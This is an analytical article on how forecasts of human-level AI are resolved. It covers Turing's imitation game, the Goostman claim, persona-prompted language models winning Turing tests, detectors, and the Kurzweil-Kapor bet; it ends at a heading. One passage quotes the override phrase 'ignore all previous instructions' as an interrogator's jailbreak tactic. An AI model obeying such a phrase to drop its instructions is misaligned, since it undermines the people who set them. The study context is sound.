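# Resolution criteria for forecasts of human-level AI: observer judgement versus reproducible tests

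## How a forecast of human-level AI gets settled

A forecast of human-level AI claims that machines will match people across most or all intellectual work by some date. This level of ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people mean quite different things by the term. A forecast's resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether it came true, and the resolver is the person, panel, platform or procedure that applies them. Some criteria depend on observers, such as an interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, a philosopher named in advance, an expert panel or a company board. Others depend on a test that anyone can rerun, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

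Some forecasts have no criteria at all. The investor Nathan Benaich and the firm Air Street Capital publish the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field whose authors make predictions for the next twelve months and grade them a year later. The ninth edition, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), came out in October 2026 and gave reasons for three of its nine predictions. It gave none for the boldest, whose full text is "AGI 2027" and which comes last in the public list, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*.

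Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast get a grade?"), a post on a small Korean blog, looked for a definition of AGI and found none. The only reason given for the forecast was that AI is progressing very fast. Lee rated four of the nine predictions easy to grade from public records, two middling, two hard, and the AGI forecast impossible.

If Benaich graded "AGI 2027" anyway in October 2027, the forecast would not meet the State of AI Report's own requirement that a prediction have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". It gives only the abbreviation "AGI" as its event and sets no threshold. The deadline is also a problem, because an October edition would come out with almost three months of 2027 left. The report has already graded one forecast too early, giving a "partial" in October to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway the November 2026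 elections, a month before the vote. The report gives a "partial" when, for example, the right event happens at the wrong size or a trend stops just short of a threshold. That grade would not suit "AGI 2027" either, because the forecast specifies neither a size nor a threshold.

Because the forecast leaves AGI undefined, a year later one reader can announce that AGI is here, another that it is nowhere near, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Lee argues in its defence that it may be more of a tenth-anniversary flourish than a measurement, and that any definition would decide the answer in advance, since AGI has already arrived under a loose definition and is decades off under a strict one. Leaving the definition blank is honest about the state of the word, but that doesn't seem enough to justify it.

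### The parts of a forecasting question

A question that somebody can settle has five parts: an event, criteria that make the event observable, a resolver, a deadline, and a scoring rule that grades the forecast against the outcome. One of the report's 2025 predictions has all five. The event was that shopping by AI agents would take off. The criteria were that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agent checkout and that advertising spending on AI agents would reach $5 billion. The report was its own resolver, the next edition was the deadline, and the possible grades were hit, partial or miss. The next edition found neither number and recorded a miss. Agents did buy things that year, as Lee points out, but the 5% threshold made it possible to judge the forecast a miss.

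The most common scoring rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) applied this rule to AI researchers' 2016 predictions about narrow tasks. By Levermore's count, the experts had expected 9 milestones to be met by the time of scoring, and 10 were. The median forecast scored 0.19. It would have scored 0.26 if the experts had put every date later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.27 if they had put every date sooner by the same factor. All three scores depend on one person's judgement of which milestones had been met, and a few different verdicts would have changed them.

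Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a forecast's criteria are precise enough. The criteria pass if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, but cannot read the forecaster's mind, could answer the question without asking what it meant. The retailer forecast nearly passes, though the clairvoyant might ask what counts as "major". Another 2025 prediction, that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery", does worse. Several groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on how much they mattered, and the prediction was graded as partially correct. "AGI 2027" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, at what cost, and whether a system available only inside a laboratory is enough.

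An easy way to pass the clairvoyant test is to ask what the resolver will decide. A clairvoyant could answer "Will this panel vote by December 2027 that AGI exists?" The wording is no longer vague, but the panel members' idea of what counts as AGI still is.

Precise wording also doesn't guarantee that the person grading a forecast will follow it. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that small hybrid models would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The record was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. A year later Google's MaxViT had reached 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many. It missed both conditions, but the report graded the prediction a hit. Two of the report's 2023 predictions had not come true when they were graded. One got a partial with the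 note "Not yet, but there's still time", the other a miss with "Not quite yet — let's give it another year". To its credit, the report publishes a justification with every verdict, which lets readers catch these inconsistencies, and tells them to treat the partials with suspicion. Its 69 graded forecasts include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

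### Rigour against relevance

The questions that are easiest to settle are often not the ones people care about, which is a reason not to write every question like the retailer one and hold the resolver to it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the rigour-relevance trade-off. They were designing forecasting tournaments about threats to human survival, where an important question may take decades to settle and one that settles next year may have little bearing on the threat.

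One proposal is to use a mixed portfolio of questions and to measure how relevant the rigorous ones are. A group of good forecasters estimates the probability of a long-run outcome X twice, first assuming that a short-run event A happens and then assuming that it doesn't. The "Evidence Ratio" is the gap between the two average estimates, divided by how much the forecasters differ among themselves within each case. In one illustration, A is an AI scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The invented probabilities for X are 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't, a gap of 35 points. If A is instead a Red Sox win in the 2030 World Series, the gap is zero, so the question isn't worth asking even though it is also easy to check.

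For questions that nobody can check in time, Karger and colleagues use what they call silver-standard measures. Two teams of strong forecasters each predict the other team's median answer and learn within days how well they did. The researchers report that such forecasts closely track ordinary ones over short periods. When they wrote, how fast that relationship weakens over decades was still a guess. The method scores forecasters against each other, so somebody would still have to decide whether human-level AI had arrived.

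### From observers to tests

Karger and colleagues treat quantifiability as a continuum, with time at one end and literary genres at the other. Resolution criteria for AI fall along a similar continuum. Near the measurable end is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a median forecast of 88% for the best score with the actual 81%. There is little room to dispute the actual score, even if people disagree about why the forecasters overshot. At the other end, someone looks at the AI and decides whether it has reached human level.

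Many forecasts are settled partly by reproducible tests and partly by judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, a detailed story of AI progress through 2027. For the numerical predictions, they calculated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75% as more data came in. For the qualitative predictions, they used their judgement and found most of them on pace. The numerical grading also required judgement, because averaging by category gave 58–66% while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and they had to explain why they preferred the lower figure.

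Wherever a criterion falls on this range, three separate things can go wrong with it.

Two competent judges may look at the same evidence and reach different verdicts, in which case the outcome depends on who was chosen to judge. Statisticians have measures of agreement between judges that correct for agreement by chance.

The criterion may also drift. The same evidence should get the same verdict in 2040 as in 2027, but people's idea of what is impressive changes, and panels lose members. What a test measures can also change while its wording stays fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), an April 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could fill in missing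 answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training, in which case its score partly measured memory rather than knowledge.

The criterion may also lack validity, meaning that it can be met even if what was forecast has not happened. The 2020 State of AI Report predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters. Anyone can count a model's parameters and get the same answer, now or in fifty years, but the count would be close to worthless as a sign of human-level AI. The opposite problem arises when a wise observer has the right thing in mind but cannot get another wise observer to agree.

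### What a published probability contains

All this gets into the forecasts themselves, because a forecaster who wants a good score has to predict the verdict. Let H be the statement "human-level AI exists by the deadline". Let *s* be the chance that the question resolves yes if H is true, and *f* the chance that it resolves yes if H is false. Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = P(H)\,s + (1 - P(H))\,f$$

Suppose two forecasters agree completely about AI and both put P(H) at 0.5. Forecaster A trusts the resolver. Forecaster B thinks the resolver will probably fail to recognise human-level AI and has a fair chance of mistaking an imitation for it.

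| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *s* | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| *f* | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| P(resolves yes) | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| P(H) after a yes | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| P(H) after a no | 0.10 | 0.43 |

A and B publish forecasts of 47.5% and 30%, which a newspaper would report as a disagreement about AI. The last two rows, calculated with Bayes' rule, matter more to anyone who hopes to learn from the resolution. The resolution nearly settles the question of human-level AI for A, but a "no" lowers B's probability of it only from 50% to 43%.

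Solving the formula for P(H) gives P(H) = (P(yes) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). A published 30% implies a P(H) of about 0.29 with A's numbers and 0.5 with B's, so readers can't infer a forecaster's belief about AI from the published figure without knowing the values of *s* and *f* the forecaster assigns to the resolver. A change in P(H) moves the forecast by *s* − *f* times as much. If a breakthrough raises P(H) by 20 points, A's forecast rises by 17 points and B's by 4.

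The same analysis applies to benchmarks. With a benchmark, *f* is the chance that a system passes without being human-level, perhaps because its developers trained for the test, and *s* is below 1 if there is a chance that nobody runs the test before the deadline. Some forecasters in Epoch AI's exercise reasoned similarly, expecting a high SWE-bench score partly because laboratories tune their models for that benchmark.

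Some forecasts are almost entirely predictions of how the resolver will judge. *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, asked how many of the report's predictions its own authors would judge true. The median forecast from 31 forecasters was 4, and the answer was 5. To do well, forecasters had to consider both the technology and how lenient the authors were likely to be.

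Platforms can annul a question whose criteria prove unworkable, which adds a third possible outcome. If that mostly happens in borderline cases, the answered questions are an unrepresentative sample. A more basic problem is that the formula only works if H has a definite meaning. "AGI 2027" doesn't have one, so two people may differ on *s*, on *f*, and on what they are assigning a probability to.

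### How much of the disagreement is about words

Sarma and colleagues find that much of the apparent disagreement about dates for human-level AI comes from different definitions of AGI and different targets. Language models drafted most of their review and the human authors checked it, so it is best read as a survey of other people's evidence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two ideas that many people would take to be nearly the same. The review is also inconsistent about what the 2047 date refers to. Its summary describes machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter uses a much weaker definition, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

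Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to compare partly because forecasters mean different stages. A computer scientist usually means the first time a capable system exists, probably inside the company that built it, while an economist means the time when it affects jobs and output. Sarma and colleagues note that "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be right. Lee compares three forecasts from 2026 that seem to span 23 years. The State of AI Report gives 2027 without a definition. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave dates of 2028 and 2030 for AI that can take over the coding at an AI laboratory. A standing panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats top-decile professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The gaps between these dates mean very little because the forecasts don't share a definition.

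Writing proper criteria has a drawback, because a forecasting platform has to choose conditions it can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the definition of human-level AI and, since a narrower definition is easier to meet, probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. The review reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In one of its examples, a 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The wording is unlikely to explain that gap, because mathematicians have a settled way of deciding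 whether a proof is correct.

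## Turing's imitation game as an experiment

Turing (1950) proposed the best-known test of human-level AI to avoid an argument about words. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* starts from the question "Can machines think?" If "machine" and "think" were defined by how people normally use them, the answer would have to come from an opinion survey such as a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about what would happen in a game.

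Three people play the imitation game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. A and B type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C and probably does best by telling the truth. Then a machine takes A's place, and Turing's new question is whether C will decide wrongly as often as when a man played the part.

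Because the players communicate by typing, the interrogator can't judge them by looks or voice, and can ask about almost any subject. The paper's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The error may have been unintentional, but making human-looking mistakes later proved to be a good way to win.

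Turing thought it a very strong objection that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would play badly, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow arithmetic. He replied that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play well. The objection implies that *s* in the previous section's formula might be low, so a failure would show little. A pass is good evidence only if *f* is low too, that is, if a machine without human-level intelligence would rarely win.

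Turing forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. He also forecast that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Settling this second forecast would require something like a Gallup poll.

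### What Turing left open

Turing's first forecast is well specified compared with "AGI 2027", because it gives a date, a time limit and a number. But anyone who wanted to settle it in 2000 would still have had to design much of the test themselves.

The judge in Turing's paper is "an average interrogator", but the paper doesn't specify which population to average over. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turing described another version in a 1952 radio broadcast, in which a jury questions a single contestant, and said that the questioners should not be experts on machines. In the original paper, the machine competes against a human foil, who is a woman in the opening description and a man in a later restatement. The paper doesn't specify how much the foil and the interrogator should have in common, which matters a good deal in practice. Turing mentioned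 using several interrogators and compiling statistics, but he set the idea aside because he was asking about imaginable computers rather than those then in working order.

The most serious gap in Turing's description of the test is the pass mark, because "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains two candidates for it. The first is a comparison with the man-woman game, in which the machine succeeds if interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man plays its part. The second is the forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin and colleagues argue that only the comparison is a pass mark and that the 70% is a prediction about progress. Turing's 1952 broadcast supports them, since he said there that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass. Unless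 he had changed his mind since 1950, he didn't think that a machine would pass just by meeting the 70% figure.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

People who wanted to run the game had to fill these gaps. Hugh Loebner put up a prize for the first program to pass, and the first contest took place in 1991 at Boston's Computer Museum, as *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) recounts. The contest ran until 2019. The best program each year won a bronze medal, regardless of its quality. The $25,000 silver medal required a program to fool half the judges in the three-player game, and the $100,000 gold required a robot body as well. Nobody won either, but a Metaculus question later used winning the silver as a condition.

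The contest's rules changed over the years, and games lasted anywhere from 5 to 25 minutes, according to Temtsin and colleagues. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that by the late 1990s the organisers had dropped an earlier restriction on topics and controlled typing speed so that programs wouldn't give themselves away by answering too fast. It also describes the 1998 winner, an Australian entry that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island. After the first contest, Shieber (1994) had concluded in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

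The first famous "pass" also came from a program with a young persona, Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The University of Reading ran the contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. The next day, its *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Goostman was the first program to pass the Turing test. One of the 30 judges, writing in Communications of the ACM, described holding five sessions of five minutes, each with a human on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. The pass mark was fooling judges more than 30% of the time, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), and Goostman fooled them 33% of the time.

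Critics objected to the persona, because judges would forgive a foreign child for odd answers and gaps in his knowledge. Their stronger objection was to the pass mark. Turing had guessed that by the year 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. The organisers restated this as "more than 30% fooled" and treated it as the definition of success. Turing's own comparison would have required interrogators to be wrong as often as they are when the game is played between two people.

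The sample was also small. According to The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, five chatbots competed. If each judge met each program once, Goostman had 30 conversations and won 10 of them. Nine wins would have been exactly 30%, so the milestone depended on one judge's verdict. The 95% confidence interval for 10 wins out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%.

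### Jones and Bergen's experiment

No version of the imitation game had proper statistics until large language models arrived. Jones and Bergen (2026) made an explicit choice wherever Turing had left one open, and they preregistered the study, including their hypotheses. Their paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in PNAS in May 2026.

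The interrogators and foils were lay people from two populations, 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as foil. The interrogator chatted with a human foil and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human, how sure they were, and why. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machine's replies came after a delay that depended on their length. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

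The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served to check that the interrogators were paying attention and that the set-up could expose a weak machine. A system won when the interrogator judged it to be the human, and it passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%.

| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate overall | Games |
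|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. All the language models received a prompt that said they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona version also told the model to be a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' wins to making mistakes as a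 human would.

Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a prompt undermines the result, because every AI system needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is fair if the question is whether a machine can pass at all. But if a forecasting question's criteria don't specify who writes the prompt, the same model can score 36% or 73%, and the resolver has to choose between them. The published results also come from only the strongest of the five prompts and seven models that the pair tried in an exploratory study.

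The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers with every system in the table. They shared a campus with the human witnesses, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. They also asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions and tried to get witnesses to say something taboo. But the undergraduates did better with all but one of the strategies, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. LLaMa's 56% is an average of 45% with undergraduates and 65% with Prolific workers. If the two groups were equally easy to fool, a gap that wide would arise by chance in only about one in 400 such experiments. A different mix of students and Prolific workers would have produced a different overall figure.

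Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in half. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, the sort of question Turing had imagined. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, said something strange or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make the model drop its role. Questions about the weather or human experience worked worst, perhaps because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as being in love. It isn't clear how much the best tactics improved accuracy, since skilful interrogators may just be more likely to think of them.

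Interrogators mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. They were right most often when they cited how a witness handled questions or something the witness didn't know. Ignorance would have counted against a machine in 1950, but by 2025 it was among the better signs that a witness was human.

### When a machine wins too often

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, the machine should win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so on a strict reading it failed a test of indistinguishability. Interrogators noticed differences between its conversations and the humans', but drew the wrong conclusion from them. An interrogator who learned to reverse their first impression would have identified the real human 73% of the time.

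Jones and Bergen ask how a machine could seem more human than a real person. They answer that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which real people match to different degrees. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often because of personality or manner. A machine can therefore beat the average person at seeming human, much as it might write better poems. They add that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

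This is a reasonable defence of the finding, but it means the test has no natural pass mark. Under a 50% rule, GPT-4.5 passes if only scores below chance count as failures, but fails if scores above chance count too.

The result is different under Turing's own comparison, the man-woman game. Temtsin and colleagues ran that game 37 times, and interrogators were wrong in 21 of them (57%). LLaMa's 56% almost matches that rate, though 37 games in New Zealand are a weak baseline for players in California and on Prolific.

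Under the Reading rule, a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. Both models meet that threshold overall, even without a persona. ELIZA nearly does too, having fooled Prolific workers in 20 of 73 games, two short of 30%.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose interrogators are only guessing. The machine's wins then behave like heads in a series of coin tosses, and a short series can easily come out at 56% heads. To tell a true win rate *p* from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of games needed is

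$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a true rate of 73% this gives 35 games. For 56% it gives 543.

Jones and Bergen had 254 games for GPT-4.5 with the persona, seven times as many as they needed to distinguish its score from 50%. For LLaMa they had 247, fewer than half the number needed. With that many games, a true win rate of 56% would differ significantly from 50% only about half the time, and LLaMa's result was on the border of significance, with a 95% interval from 50% to roughly 62%. UC San Diego calls LLaMa's score statistically indistinguishable from the humans', but it would be safer to say there weren't enough games to tell.

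Failing to find a difference is also much easier than showing that there isn't one. Showing that a machine with a true rate of 50% is within five points of that rate takes about 860 games for the same 80% chance of success. If a machine passes whenever its rate is "not significantly below chance", one that is truly below chance is more likely to pass in a smaller experiment. GPT-4.5 without its persona met this criterion on Prolific, where it won 32 of 76 games, or 42%. At the same rate over about 110 games, it would have failed. The ELIZA check guards against inattentive interrogators, but it can't make up for a small sample when the machine is close to human.

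Running more games reduces sampling error but doesn't fix the other problems. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an online game called "Human or Not?" collected more than 10 million conversations in its first month. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. The sampling error on those figures is negligible, but it is hard to say what they measure, because chats lasted two minutes and players could pretend to be bots to mislead each other.

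### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes split between two witnesses leaves little time for questioning, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study with longer games. In this study, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. Both language models passed again, with GPT-5 winning 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

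All three figures are lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific, where GPT-4.5 won 76%, LLaMa 65% and ELIZA 27%. The GPT comparison changes both the game length and the model. The LLaMa comparison is cleaner because the model and persona stayed the same, but a nine-point drop over this many games could easily be chance. Still, the pattern suggests that interrogators do better with more time, though how much better they would do in an hour is unknown.

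Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they set no time limit. They brought participants to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and used GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games, in a median time of about 12 minutes. The paper suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier passes.

Its own data don't support that very well. Duration had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right, and the typical game was shorter than the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. The choice of machine looks like a better explanation. The team used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, instead of GPT-4 because it cost less, and prompted it to answer in formal language in up to two sentences. The persona that won in California was nearly the opposite, a teenager who used slang. Temtsin and colleagues think the failure may carry over to other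 language models, but they tested only one model with one prompt, which is weak evidence about the others.

Smaller studies have changed the format. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people into three-minute group chats with small open models, and the participants told humans from models with 72% accuracy. The models' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which must have made them easier to identify. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. These judges could hear tone of voice, which Turing had excluded by using typed answers.

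None of these experiments recruited expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers, following a remark Turing made in 1952. Jones and Bergen leave experts to future work, along with rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback and tests of an hour or more. Ray Kurzweil had, however, written rules for a much longer test long before, as part of a bet. The newest model tested in any of the experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results probably understate what current models could do with a good persona.

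### Measuring the judge as well as the machine

An old objection to the game is that people are easily fooled, so a pass may show only that the judge was poor. Jones and Bergen largely accept the premise. They say the test measures human behaviour and inference at least as much as it measures machines, and they suggest treating it as a test of humanlikeness, with intelligence only part of what it measures. They still think the result is informative because, unlike a fixed benchmark, it shows whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

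They also dispute that the judges were simply gullible. Many of those who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it was ruder or more sarcastic than they expected an AI to be. In the three-party game, judges compare the machine with a real person, so excuses for odd behaviour can't get it chosen more than 50% of the time. Goostman's record is consistent with this, since it had a good excuse and was chosen a third of the time in a paired design. The argument is weaker against tricks of style, because a persona that matches what judges expect of a human could beat a real person who isn't trying very hard.

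In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may fail either because the two texts contain no usable difference or because the judge misses it. To separate these causes, they showed 3,824 people a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a human and one by an AI. Each person made a single choice. They also trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The model distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%, so the difference had shrunk only a little.

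People's performance fell much further. Their sensitivity was measured on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for an unbiased judge. Scores fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 among people asked to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 among those asked to find the human's. GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2 on either task. People still treated long answers as a sign of AI, although GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long. Frequent chatbot users had partly adjusted when looking for the AI's answer, whereas Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot experience in live conversation.

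These were single answers with no chance to ask a follow-up question, so they provide little evidence about how a determined interrogator would perform. They do expose two weaknesses in a criterion that relies on lay judges: the judges' habits can become outdated from one model to the next, and their accuracy depends on how the question is worded. People did much worse when asked "which is the human?", the question Jones and Bergen used, than when asked "which is the AI?", even though answering one question also answers the other.

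In the original experiment each conversation had only one interrogator, so nobody can calculate how often two interrogators would have agreed about the same game. But the transcripts are public, so other judges can assess them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Jones, tested software judges on 557 of the paired conversations. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. The software could not ask its own questions. The best judges were also newer than the models they were judging, which may have helped if their training data included those models' writing. Even so, many of the conversations that fooled people contained enough evidence to identify the machine.

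The persona also reduced the accuracy of the newer language model, Claude, which was 96% against witnesses without a persona and 59% against witnesses with one. The human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%, and GPTZero's hardly changed.

Replacing the interrogators with GPTZero would make the verdict on a given transcript easy to reproduce, but GPT-4.5 would clearly fail instead of passing. It would also change what the test measures. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Claude, which judges by what the witnesses say, identified ELIZA in every game.

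## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the long Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site for bets on important questions run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The detailed terms give the computer until the end of 2029, although "by 2029" could mean the start of that year.

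Kurzweil has said the rules took months to negotiate. They proved useful in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet. He replied that he had not won, objecting to the five-minute limit and the child persona. Without agreed terms, Kurzweil could have claimed victory, and Kapor could have disputed it only with his own opinion.

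### Why each side expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of this learning is tacit and never gets into books. He thought a computer that had read a whole library would still lack a body, feelings and awareness, and that a smart, determined judge could expose it by asking about what it is like to be human. Kapor granted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since he thought both relied on recalling facts.

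Kurzweil based his case on exponential growth in computing. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations per second, and expected ordinary silicon chips to match that before 2020. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In Kurzweil (2002), *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument, and replied that machines would learn by dealing with people directly. He added that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass the test, because it has to invent a human past while the human foils can remember theirs.

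Neither man foresaw that machines would learn to converse mostly from text. Language models did this without brain scans, which counts against Kurzweil's route. Kapor's argument has fared worse so far, since questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. But two hours of questioning by someone who knows what to ask could still prove Kapor right.

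### From the committee to the verdict

The published rules, KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), put a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and they choose a third member who holds a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. If either man is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with a person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay.

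The committee uses "its best judgment" to pick three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, but they need no particular expertise. Judges and foils must be unenhanced humans, as people understood the term in 2001, and the rules count using an external computer as an enhancement. That presumably bars judges from pasting the conversation into an AI detector, although detectors have done better than people at this task.

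In each trial, every judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three foils, for two hours apiece. This comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils try to be as human as possible, and all four candidates may make up their life stories. Afterwards each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

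- **Verdict condition:** at least two of the three judges label it human.
- **Ranking condition:** its median rank is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The median of three ranks is the middle one, so a computer ranked 1, 3 and 4 has a median of 3. Ties count in the computer's favour.

Kurzweil, the other committee members and the Foundation can all call a test session, and whoever calls it selects the computer. A committee member who wants an early session has to find the money for it. The Foundation may refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

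### How often an indistinguishable machine would pass

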